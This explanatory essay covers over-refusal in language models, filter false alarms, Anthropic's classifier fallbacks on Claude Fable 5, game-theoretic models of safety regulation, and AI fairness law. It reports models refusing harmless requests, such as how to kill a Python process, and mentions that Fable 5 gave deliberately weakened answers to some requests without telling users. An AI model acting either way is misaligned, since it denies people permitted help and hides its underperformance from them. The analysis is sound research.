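Suppose a model scores each request by starting at −2 and adding points for certain features, and refuses if the total is above zero. Its developers train it to refuse a question about how to kill a neighbour. The question has two of these features, the word "kill" and a human victim. Training on this example alone gives both the same number of points, because nothing in the example favours one over the other. A programmer then asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

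| Training | Points for "kill" | Points for a human victim | Score, killing a neighbour | Score, killing a process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Light | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Heavy | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Heavy, with harmless examples added | 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

After light training, the model refuses the dangerous question and answers the programmer. The developers might continue training so that the model also refuses disguised versions of the dangerous question. Heavy training does this, but it also makes the model refuse the programmer. In the last row, the developers have added harmless questions containing the word "kill", so the training gives most of the points to the human victim instead of to that word.

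Real models use far more features and combine them in more complex ways, but gradient interference between dangerous and harmless requests can have the same effect.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports a real case of the programmer's problem. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, refused to explain how to kill a Python process on the grounds that it could not help harm "any living being, including a Python process". A later Llama model refused to help create a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. Al Hasan and Biswas think such models react to surface signs of risk without identifying what the user wants. The refusals fit that explanation, but they cannot show what happened inside the models.

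Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data does not always prevent over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues included some, and it still rose under their best fixes. The lookalikes have to cover the many ways an innocent request can resemble a dangerous one, and developers cannot list them all.

### Over-refusal across models

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using four sets of English prompts. They had another language model classify each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table gives results for some of the models on OR-Bench, which includes many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

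| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

If a company's policy allowed unsafe answers to at most 1% of the harmful prompts, ten of the audited models would pass. Among those ten, the rate of over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, ranged from 0.17% to 11.12%, so passing is a poor guide to how often a model over-refuses. Alibaba's Qwen models would pass with very little over-refusal. Airavata, a model for Indian users, had the highest over-refusal of all the audited models and would still fail.

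Across all the models, the correlation between the rates of over-refusal and unsafe answers was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that you can learn almost nothing about one rate from the other. With so few models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

A zero correlation also would not mean that a developer could make a particular model safer without increasing over-refusal. Making a model more cautious tends to reduce unsafe answers and increase over-refusal, which pushes the correlation down. Making it better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones reduces both, which pushes the correlation up. Across models whose developers did different amounts of each, the two effects can cancel out.

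The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on the choice of test. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.56% of those in XSTest, a smaller set that pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones. Teuken, a European model, showed the reverse pattern, refusing 4.62% on OR-Bench and 11.11% on XSTest. A developer could therefore report a low rate by choosing the benchmark on which its model refuses less.

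The choice of judge model affects estimates of unsafe answers more than estimates of over-refusal. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges, the correlation between their estimates was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for unsafe answers. On ToxiGen, a set of harmless and hateful prompts about demographic groups, the estimated rate of unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. Under a 1% threshold, the model would pass with the first judge and fail with the second. A policy that limits only unsafe answers therefore leaves out over-refusal, which is easier to measure consistently.

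Over-refusal also affects some groups more than others, so training meant to protect people from abuse can make a model less useful to them. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. In another test, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a statement from someone proud to be Jewish.

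Some groups may get too little protection. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of the hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any combination of model and group. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training data contains many examples about race and religion and few about disability, but they did not examine the data.

The audit leaves out commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers may train them differently and add filters. These systems can refuse harmless requests that the underlying model would have answered.

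### The arithmetic of filters

A filter can block many harmless requests even if it blocks only a small share of them. Suppose people send a system 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter blocks 95 of the harmful requests and 1% of the other 999,900. It therefore blocks 9,999 harmless requests, about 105 for each harmful one it blocks.

The developer can usually make a filter stricter or looser by changing its cut-off. The table adds two other settings of the same imaginary filter.

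| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of blocked requests | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% | 12.5 |
| Medium | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 600 |
| Strict | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 9,999 |

The last column measures the loss from making the filter stricter, as the Lagrange multiplier does in the hiring example. Moving from the loose setting to the medium one catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. Moving from medium to strict catches only four more harmful requests and blocks almost 40,000 more harmless ones. Both the medium and strict settings satisfy a policy that only requires a filter to catch 95% of harmful requests.

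Accuracy is a poor guide here, as it is with melanoma detectors, because it favors having no filter, which makes only 100 mistakes, over the medium filter, which makes 10,004. The choice should depend on how much harm a missed request could do. Blocking 600 recipe questions could easily be worthwhile if it stops one serious attempt to build a biological weapon, but not if it only stops one rude joke.

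A filter with a low error rate per request can also interrupt individual users often. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests at random, someone who sends 50 of them has about a 39% chance of at least one interruption. In practice, wrong flags are concentrated in certain topics, so a virologist may see them many times a day while someone who asks about cooking may never see one.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

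Anthropic accepted a high rate of false alarms from its classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. These were separate AI systems that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation*, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the system told the user. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. A small group of approved users could use the same underlying model, with some restrictions removed, as Claude Mythos 5.

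The safeguards did well at their main task. In one outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used any of 30 publicly known ways to get round safeguards. Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average could hide a much higher rate for biologists. If 2% of sessions were about biology and all of them had a fallback, while 3% of other sessions did, the overall rate would still be 4.9%.

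Anthropic accepted false alarms mainly because it believed that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that such a person could disguise the work as ordinary research. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the dangerous and useful parts of biology are often hard to separate. Scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and they have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology requests at launch, including many that were almost certainly harmless.

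The other reason was that, according to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biologists lost little from the broad filter compared with a delay, because they would have been using Opus either way, and everyone else got a better model. But biologists did lose a great deal that Fable 5 with a precise filter would have given them.

The launch quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) gives a detailed example. Patro maintains salmon, a program that biologists use to measure gene activity, and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. This was a software engineering task, although the software was for biology, and earlier Claude models had helped with several similar projects. After Patro had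 prepared a long description of the work, Fable 5 immediately flagged the request on safety grounds and offered to send it to Opus 4.8.

Complaints can reveal a loss only if users know about it. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to some AI development requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Someone who received one of those answers could easily have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

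Fable 5 was unavailable for part of June because of US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it returned with an additional classifier. On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. It had rewritten the rules for which requests the classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and had asked internal and external experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

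After Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, the model could answer questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology much more often, but complaints continued. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

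The 85% figure probably overstates how much of the lost usefulness Anthropic recovered. Users lose little from a fallback when the weaker model can answer just as well, as it often can with a simple medical question, but they lose more when the task needs the stronger model. If 85 of every 100 fallbacks were for simple questions, with a loss of 1 unit each, and the other 15 were for research, with a loss of 20 units each, the total loss would be 385 units. Removing all 85 simple fallbacks would reduce it to 300, a fall of only 22%.

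It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic said that its classifier had become better at making subtle distinctions and would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research requests, but it did not give a miss rate in its announcement. If the miss rate stayed the same, the original filter could have blocked far fewer harmless requests without missing more dangerous ones, and much of the loss came from releasing the model before a better filter was ready.

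### Later changes to the safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the earlier 85% reduction more narrowly, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about research and development in the life sciences still went to the Opus models.

The company also reported that its cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that let users ask Fable 5.1 to find weaknesses in software, although the safeguards still blocked requests to build attacks that use them. A request that was correctly blocked under the old rules could therefore be allowed under the new ones without any improvement in the classifier's judgement.

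For professionals, Anthropic has relied on checking who the user is. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for their work. The program had enrolled its first participants by September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. With the next version, life sciences researchers can apply for advanced capabilities through the same program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Verification gives the system information that the request alone lacks, so it could reduce false alarms without loosening the filter for everyone. Researchers whom Anthropic has not approved still face those false alarms.

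Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives a rare direct measure of how much safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Some of the 5.1-point difference could be due to chance, and the test does not cover biology research, where the restrictions are broader. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Anthropic scored Fable 5.1 zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. Neither loss would have appeared in a benchmark run with the safeguards switched off.

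## How a threshold changes what developers invest in

Developers usually know about a threshold before they finish a system, so the threshold can affect how much they spend on safety, which company does the work and whether they release anything. Some researchers study these choices with game theory. They write down what each company earns and pays, assume that each does what is best for itself, and work out what the companies would choose. The answer depends partly on how the researchers assume compliance affects a product's value.

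### An auction for compliance

In Bornstein and colleagues' simplest model, a regulator bars any system below a threshold, and passing costs a developer *p*. If having its system on the market is worth more than *p*, the developer does best by spending exactly *p* and has no reason to exceed the threshold. Otherwise, it stays out of the market.

Their proposed remedy is an auction. The regulator pairs the passing systems at random and gives a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the more compliant system in each pair. The losers can still sell their systems but cannot recover what they spent. If a developer values the bonus at *w*, its best spending is

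*p* + *w* × *F*(*w*) − the area under *F* from 0 to *w*,

where *F*(*z*) is the share of competing developers who value the bonus at less than *z*.

Suppose *p* is 0.50 and developers' values for the bonus are spread evenly between 0 and 0.50. A developer that values the bonus at *w* then does best by spending 0.50 + *w*². If it values the bonus at 0.30 and the right to sell its system at 0.70, it spends 0.59. It beats 60% of its rivals, so its expected payoff is 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.59 = 0.29. Under the threshold alone, it would spend 0.50 and earn 0.20.

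The value of 0.70 does not depend on how compliant the system is. Suppose instead that every 0.10 a developer spends on compliance lowers its system's value by 0.05, perhaps because the system refuses more harmless requests. The table assumes each developer's two values originally add up to 1.

| | Spending | Value of the system on sale | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone, constant value | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
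| Auction, constant value | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Threshold alone, falling value | 0 | Not released | 0 |
| Auction, falling value | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

When value falls, the threshold alone drives this developer out of the market, because passing would cost it 0.50 and reduce the system's value to 0.45. The auction keeps the developer in, but the bonus leads it to reduce the value further, to 0.42. Rewarding developers for exceeding a threshold is therefore riskier than it looks in the original equations, because the reward can lead them to do more harm.

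Bornstein and colleagues report that, compared with the threshold alone, the auction raises spending on compliance by "upwards of" 20% and participation by "upwards of" 15%. The second figure must be close to a maximum, because participation is similar under both schemes when passing is very cheap or very expensive. Both figures are calculated from assumed distributions of developers' values, not observed in real companies. The threshold alone offers no bonus, so some of the gain may come from the extra money. Comparing the auction with a flat payment to everyone who passes would show how much the competition adds.

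They did test their assumption that more compliance costs more. They trained image classifiers to recognise gender and raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%. The average gap in error rates between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption, but they reported only the fairness scores, so the test does not show whether the classifiers' value stayed constant. Collecting more data is also one of the fixes least likely to reduce that value.

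### A minimum that lowers safety

A threshold can also change who does the safety work. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, two companies build a product in turn. A general developer makes a base system, such as a large language model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator may set a minimum safety level for either company or both. The developer brings the system to a safety level *s*₀, and the specialist then raises it to *s*₁. Their payoffs are

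developer: δ*rs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)².

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of the work. Because the costs are quadratic, each extra unit of safety costs a company more than the one before. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

Suppose the companies split revenue equally, *r* is 2, and both cost coefficients are 0.5. Each company then receives 1 for every unit of final safety, and adding *x* units costs it 0.5*x*². With no rule, each company earns the most by adding 1 unit. Final safety is 2, and each earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

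Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8, which is below its current level of 2. The developer can then add nothing and leave the specialist to comply. The specialist spends 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.62 and receives 1.8, so it still earns 0.18, which is better than walking away. The developer earns 1.8 instead of 1.5, and final safety falls to 1.8.

| Minimum for the specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
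|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 2.47 | 0 |

Without the rule, the specialist adds 1 unit to whatever it receives, so any cut by the developer lowers final safety and the developer's own revenue. With the rule, the specialist has to make up any shortfall from the minimum. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. Below 1.5, the developer would lose too much revenue by adding nothing. Above 2, the specialist would drop out if it had to do all the work, so the developer does just enough to keep it involved.

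Laufer and colleagues proved that some minimum just below the unregulated level has this effect whenever the companies' shares are fixed and neither takes all the revenue. In their full model, the companies bargain over the shares after the regulator announces the rule. If they choose the split that maximizes their total profit under a minimum of 1.8, the developer gets about 89% of the revenue and each company adds 0.9 to safety. Their total profit is then 2.79, compared with 1.98 under an equal split and 3 without the rule. Bargaining therefore recovers most of the lost profit, but final safety is still 1.8.

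### Minimums for both companies

If the developer has to meet a minimum of its own, it cannot leave all the safety work to the specialist. Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 2 from the developer and 4 from the finished product. Each company adds 2 units of safety at a cost of 2 and receives 4, so each earns 2 instead of 1.5. Safety is twice as high as it would be without a rule.

The companies would not reach this result on their own, because each pays the full cost of its work but receives only half the revenue from it. They could promise each other to add 2 units, but once the developer had added its 2, the specialist could earn 2.5 by adding only 1. The rule prevents this by making the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues proved that, for any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, raising both minimums above the unregulated levels by a small enough amount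 makes both better off.

They also give an example with one developer and three specialists in different fields. A minimum for the specialists alone lowered final safety in two of the three fields and in total. Adding a lower minimum for the developer prevented this.

This is a strong argument for regulating both companies, but only if customers pay for safety. If *r* were zero, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so a minimum could not lower their investment. The equations also treat safety as the product's only quality, so in them a fix cannot make anything else worse.

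### Performance and safety together

A second version of the model includes performance. The cost of adding *a* units of performance and *s* units of safety is

*c*ₐ*a*² + *c*ₛ*s*² + 2*kas*,

where *k* is the *cross-term*. If *k* is positive, working on both qualities costs more than the two jobs would cost separately, for example because safety training damages skills that the developer then has to restore. If *k* is negative, each job makes the other cheaper, as better data might. At zero, the costs are independent.

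Suppose the companies again split revenue equally, customers pay 2 for each unit of performance or safety, and *c*ₐ and *c*ₛ are both 0.5. A company that has to add *s* units of safety then does best by adding 1 − 2*ks* units of performance. The table compares the finished product without a rule and with the same minimums as before, 2 for the developer and 4 for the finished product.

| Cross-term *k* | Performance, no rule | Safety, no rule | Performance, both minimums | Safety, both minimums |
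|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.60 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.40 | 4 |

In this example, minimums for both companies raise both safety and performance only when the cross-term is negative. When it is positive, performance drops by almost three-quarters. Each company still earns slightly more (2.22 instead of 2.14) because customers in the example value safety as much as performance. If customers cared mainly about performance, the same minimums would make the product worse for them.

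In simulations by Laufer and colleagues, companies facing a negative cross-term exceeded the required safety level. When the cross-term was large and positive and only one company had to meet a safety minimum, that company worked on safety and the other on performance, which avoided the extra cost of doing both. Setting a minimum for both companies can prevent this division of labour, because each then has to do some of the safety work.

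The sign of the cross-term matters most in this version, and the experiments on safety training suggest that the sign depends on the training method. The cross-term affects only costs. Extra safety always adds revenue, so over-refusal counts as a loss only if the measure of performance includes it.

### Specialists who compete

A newer model suggests that the backfiring result may not be general. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one provider of a language model and several firms that use it and compete for customers. Accidents caused by the language model cost the firms money, and both the provider and the firms can reduce these accidents by collecting safety data. In this setting, a minimum for the firms never reduces the provider's investment.

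Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper using a simple cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Two more specific reasons seem to follow from the equations. The first is that each firm aims for a total level of safety instead of adding a fixed amount. Suppose a firm wants the equivalent of 100 safety examples. If the provider supplies 40, the firm collects 60, and if the provider supplies only 20, the firm collects 80. The provider could already leave work to the firm without a rule, so a minimum of 90 changes nothing.

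The other reason is that the provider invests before it negotiates its fee, so it can charge for part of the work it saves the firms. If the minimum rises to 120, the provider's examples still save the firms from collecting their own, and it has no reason to supply fewer. In the earlier model, the companies fix their shares before the developer starts work, so the developer cannot charge more for doing a better job.

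Strict rules can still do harm in Tsoy's model by lowering profits, which may lead firms to stop using the language model or the provider to leave the market. But Tsoy assumes that more investment in safety "will not decrease the LLM's utility", on the grounds that companies already aim for the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness and that more data helps them get closer to it. This is reasonable for a firm trying to stop a travel chatbot from giving bad legal advice, but it does not cover a regulator who requires more safety than the company would choose, which is when a loss of usefulness is most likely.

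### A safety limit that always costs performance

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, make the opposite assumption. In their model, the most useful answer to a question differs from the safest one. A company chooses what share of its training examples to label with each kind of answer, and its system learns a blend of the two. Let *L* be the average squared difference between the most useful and the safest answers, and τ the largest average squared difference from the safest answers that the company can allow without damaging its reputation. With unlimited data, its loss of performance is

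(√*L* − √τ)²,

as long as τ is below *L*. If *L* is 1 and τ is 0.64, the loss is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Tightening τ to 0.36 raises the loss to 0.16. More data cannot reduce it, but the loss is smaller when useful and safe answers are more alike.

The paper uses this result to study competition between large companies and new ones. Large companies may face stricter limits because they attract more attention from regulators and the public. A newcomer with no safety limit can train entirely on the most useful answers, so it needs only a finite amount of data to outperform a large company with an infinite amount. With a rate of learning estimated from real language models, tightening τ from 0.64 to 0.36 would cut the data the newcomer needs to about a sixtieth. The newcomer doesn't get this advantage if the large company has little data, because the shortage then limits the large company's performance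 more than the safety rule does.

If customers choose the system that performs best, a threshold that applies only to large companies could also backfire by moving customers to a less safe competitor. Jagadeesan and colleagues study only whether the newcomer can compete, so they don't estimate how many customers would switch or how overall safety would change. The loss in their model also depends on their assumptions, just as the absence of a loss in the auction model depends on that model's assumptions. A company in their model can only change the mix of labels, whereas real developers can also look for a training method that does less damage.

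### Data that could test the assumptions

Developers could measure how compliance relates to performance instead of assuming it. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, do this for classifiers. The developer in their model tries to minimise its system's error plus any fines for exceeding limits on unfairness and loss of privacy. To find out how accuracy, fairness and privacy conflict, they train many versions of a classifier at different levels of fairness and privacy and estimate the Pareto frontier from the results.

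A regulator could use such estimates to set fines. If narrowing a fairness gap by another percentage point costs a developer the equivalent of $3,000 in lost accuracy and the fine for not doing so is $2,000, the developer will pay the fine. Yaghini and colleagues also found, in a simulation of a system that classifies faces by gender, that regulators who announced their requirements first could enforce stronger privacy protection than those who waited for the developer to act.

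Accuracy is still not the same as value to customers. To test the auction model's assumption that value is constant, a company could randomly give some customers a version that barely passes the threshold and others a stricter version, then compare usage and renewal rates. If customers with the stricter version used it less, the model would need a term for that loss. The company would also have to ask people who are affected by the system but do not pay for it, such as job applicants, because their losses would not appear in its sales.

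The backfiring result depends on how specialists respond to a safer base system, which researchers could study when one is released. If specialists did as much safety work as before, their behaviour would fit the model by Laufer and colleagues, and a weak minimum for specialists alone would be risky. If they cut their safety work by about as much as the base system had improved, their behaviour would fit Tsoy's model better. Researchers would need records of what specialists spent on safety as well as the safety scores of their finished products, because the scores alone do not show who did the work. Contracts would also help by showing whether a developer can charge more for a safer system after building it.

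## What the law asks of a system changed to comply

Few real rules work like those in these models, where a regulator sets a minimum score and bars every system below it. Many let the developer choose the minimum, and some require a company only to publish its score. A rule's effect depends on whether it sets a number, whether anyone checks the rest of the system after a fix, and how much performance a developer may refuse to give up.

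| Rule | Level to reach | Check on the rest of the system after a fix | Loss that excuses not fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Appropriate", with no number | New assessment if the change is substantial | Not stated |
| US plans for changes to medical AI | Set separately for each device | Tests agreed in advance | No duty to make the change |
| New York City hiring audits | None | None | No duty to fix |
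| US four-fifths guideline | 0.80, as a rule of thumb | None | The fairer option is not "substantially equally valid" |
| US credit rules until July 2026 | None | None | The fairer option does not "reasonably" work as well |

The settlement over Meta's housing ads is unusual in setting several exact numbers.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, look for bias in their data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties, mainly because the technical standards were late. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

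The Act sets neither a minimum accuracy nor a maximum gap between groups. Developers have to list their metrics, explain why they suit the system, and state the accuracy they expect overall and for relevant groups. An inspector with those figures from before and after a fix could see whether any group had lost accuracy. But in most cases developers assess their own compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the forthcoming European standard on accuracy to cover procedure and leave the hardest choices, such as acceptable error rates, to developers and enforcement agencies.

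Developers also can't measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each. The amendment lets them use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in any AI system, but only where strictly necessary.

A fix requires a new assessment only if it is a *substantial modification*, a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. The new assessment covers all the high-risk duties, not only the metric that prompted the fix. For example, a vendor that retrained its hiring model to narrow a gap and lost accuracy might have to show again that the model's accuracy was appropriate. If the vendor had described the retraining in its original assessment, it would not need a new one, and applicants would depend on how carefully it had planned the tests.

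The law's treatment of older systems could discourage thorough fixes. According to Cooley, a model on the market before the deadline is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Suppose a vendor began selling a biased hiring model in 2026. Rebuilding it with better data in 2028 would probably make it subject to those duties, while a small change to a cut-off might not. The vendor would then have a reason to prefer the small change, which is also more likely to level down.

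The Act does not specify how much accuracy a developer must give up to reduce bias. It requires developers to balance their duties appropriately, and Bambauer and Zarsky criticise it for setting neither minimum requirements nor priorities among those duties. One developer could keep an accurate model that performs unevenly across groups, another could choose a less accurate model that performs more evenly, and both could claim to comply.

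### Planned changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before companies can sell them, and a company normally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let companies seek authorisation for such changes in advance by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan for an AI product should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol.

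A plan for a melanoma detector might require retraining to raise the share of melanomas the detector catches on dark skin. It could also require that the share caught on light skin fall by no more than one percentage point, and that false alarms rise by no more than two. A retrained version that failed any of these tests would stay off the market.

This rule comes closer than the others to checking for off-target effects, because the company has to commit to its tests before it sees the results. But the company proposes the tests itself, and the plan covers only changes it has foreseen. The rule also permits a fix without requiring one, so a company that found a gap between groups could leave the authorised version unchanged unless another duty obliged it to act.

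### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that rely heavily on automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor examine each tool at least once a year and publish a summary. The summary gives either selection rates or the rates at which people score above the median, along with impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

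The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has met its duty under this law, although it could still face a discrimination claim under another. Publishing the selection rates as well as the ratio lets readers recognise levelling down. In the earlier hiring example, an employer could raise its ratio from 0.60 to 0.80 by selecting 75 fewer people from group A. Two successive audits would then show the selection rate for A falling from 30% to 22.5% while the rate for B stayed at 18%. Readers still could not tell whether the tool had become better or worse at finding good employees, because the audit doesn't cover accuracy.

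### The less discriminatory alternative

The four-fifths ratio helps answer only the first question in a US disparate-impact case, which concerns a practice that burdens one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), a court asks whether the practice causes a disproportionate burden, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. The person suing has to prove that the alternative exists. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 can therefore win if no fairer model would meet the same business need.

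Courts and agencies have used several wordings for how well a fairer alternative must work, and none of them includes a number. The federal employment guidelines tell employers to choose the fairer of two procedures that are "substantially equally valid". Bank examiners have looked for an alternative that is "approximately equally effective", and some courts have required one that is "equally effective". In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development rejected "equally effective" and required only that another practice could serve the same interests. A fairer model that lost half a percentage point of accuracy might pass under all these wordings except "equally effective". If it lost three points, lawyers could argue either side under most of them.

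US law also limits how an employer may make the fix. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, has banned different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. In the hiring example, the fix that reduced performance the least used a separate cut-off for each group. If the groups were races or sexes, that fix would probably be illegal, and the employer would have to look for another model or accept a larger drop in performance.

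### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely stopped pressing companies to make such fixes. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the main US law against discrimination in lending, published a final rule stating that this law does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and replaced language in place since 1977 that said Congress intended an "effects test". The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its inspections and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes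 to Regulation B* (2026).

The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which interprets the law for the rest of the government, issued an opinion on employment discrimination on June 9. It concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them, including in the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. Under the opinion, an employer defending a practice needs to show only that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. Most hiring models with any predictive value could meet that standard, however much their selection rates differ between groups.

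The government's personnel office removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules on July 31. The EEOC expected its rescission of the parts that interpret the law to be final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

These steps change what federal agencies enforce, but they don't repeal the statutes or bind the courts. Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added in 1991, and workers can still sue under them. Former agency leaders have called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. An employer that relied on the opinion and stopped testing its model could lose a lawsuit if a judge disagreed. In lending, it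 is also unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's new reading. Companies therefore still have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a fairer model, now with less official guidance.

### The dispute over Upstart's lending model

The most detailed public argument about that question predates these changes. Upstart runs an online lending platform whose model predicts whether applicants will default or repay early, based partly on their education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of a historically black university more than similar applicants from elsewhere. The group used three fictional borrowers in its test, and Bambauer and Zarsky point out that the universities it compared also differed in their graduates' typical incomes.

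Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund agreed that December to let an independent monitor examine the real model. The monitor, a team led by the law firm Relman Colfax, found no evidence that any single input was standing in for race or sex. But it found a gap in approval rates between black and white applicants, with an impact ratio below 0.90. The monitor used 0.90 instead of 0.80 as the ratio below which Upstart should look for a fairer model, and Upstart adopted that threshold.

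The monitor then searched for alternatives by dropping some inputs and changing the training settings. It measured performance with Upstart's error score. The formula for that score is confidential, so outsiders cannot convert its points into dollars or defaults. In a 2022 report, Relman Colfax focused on two candidates.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
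| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
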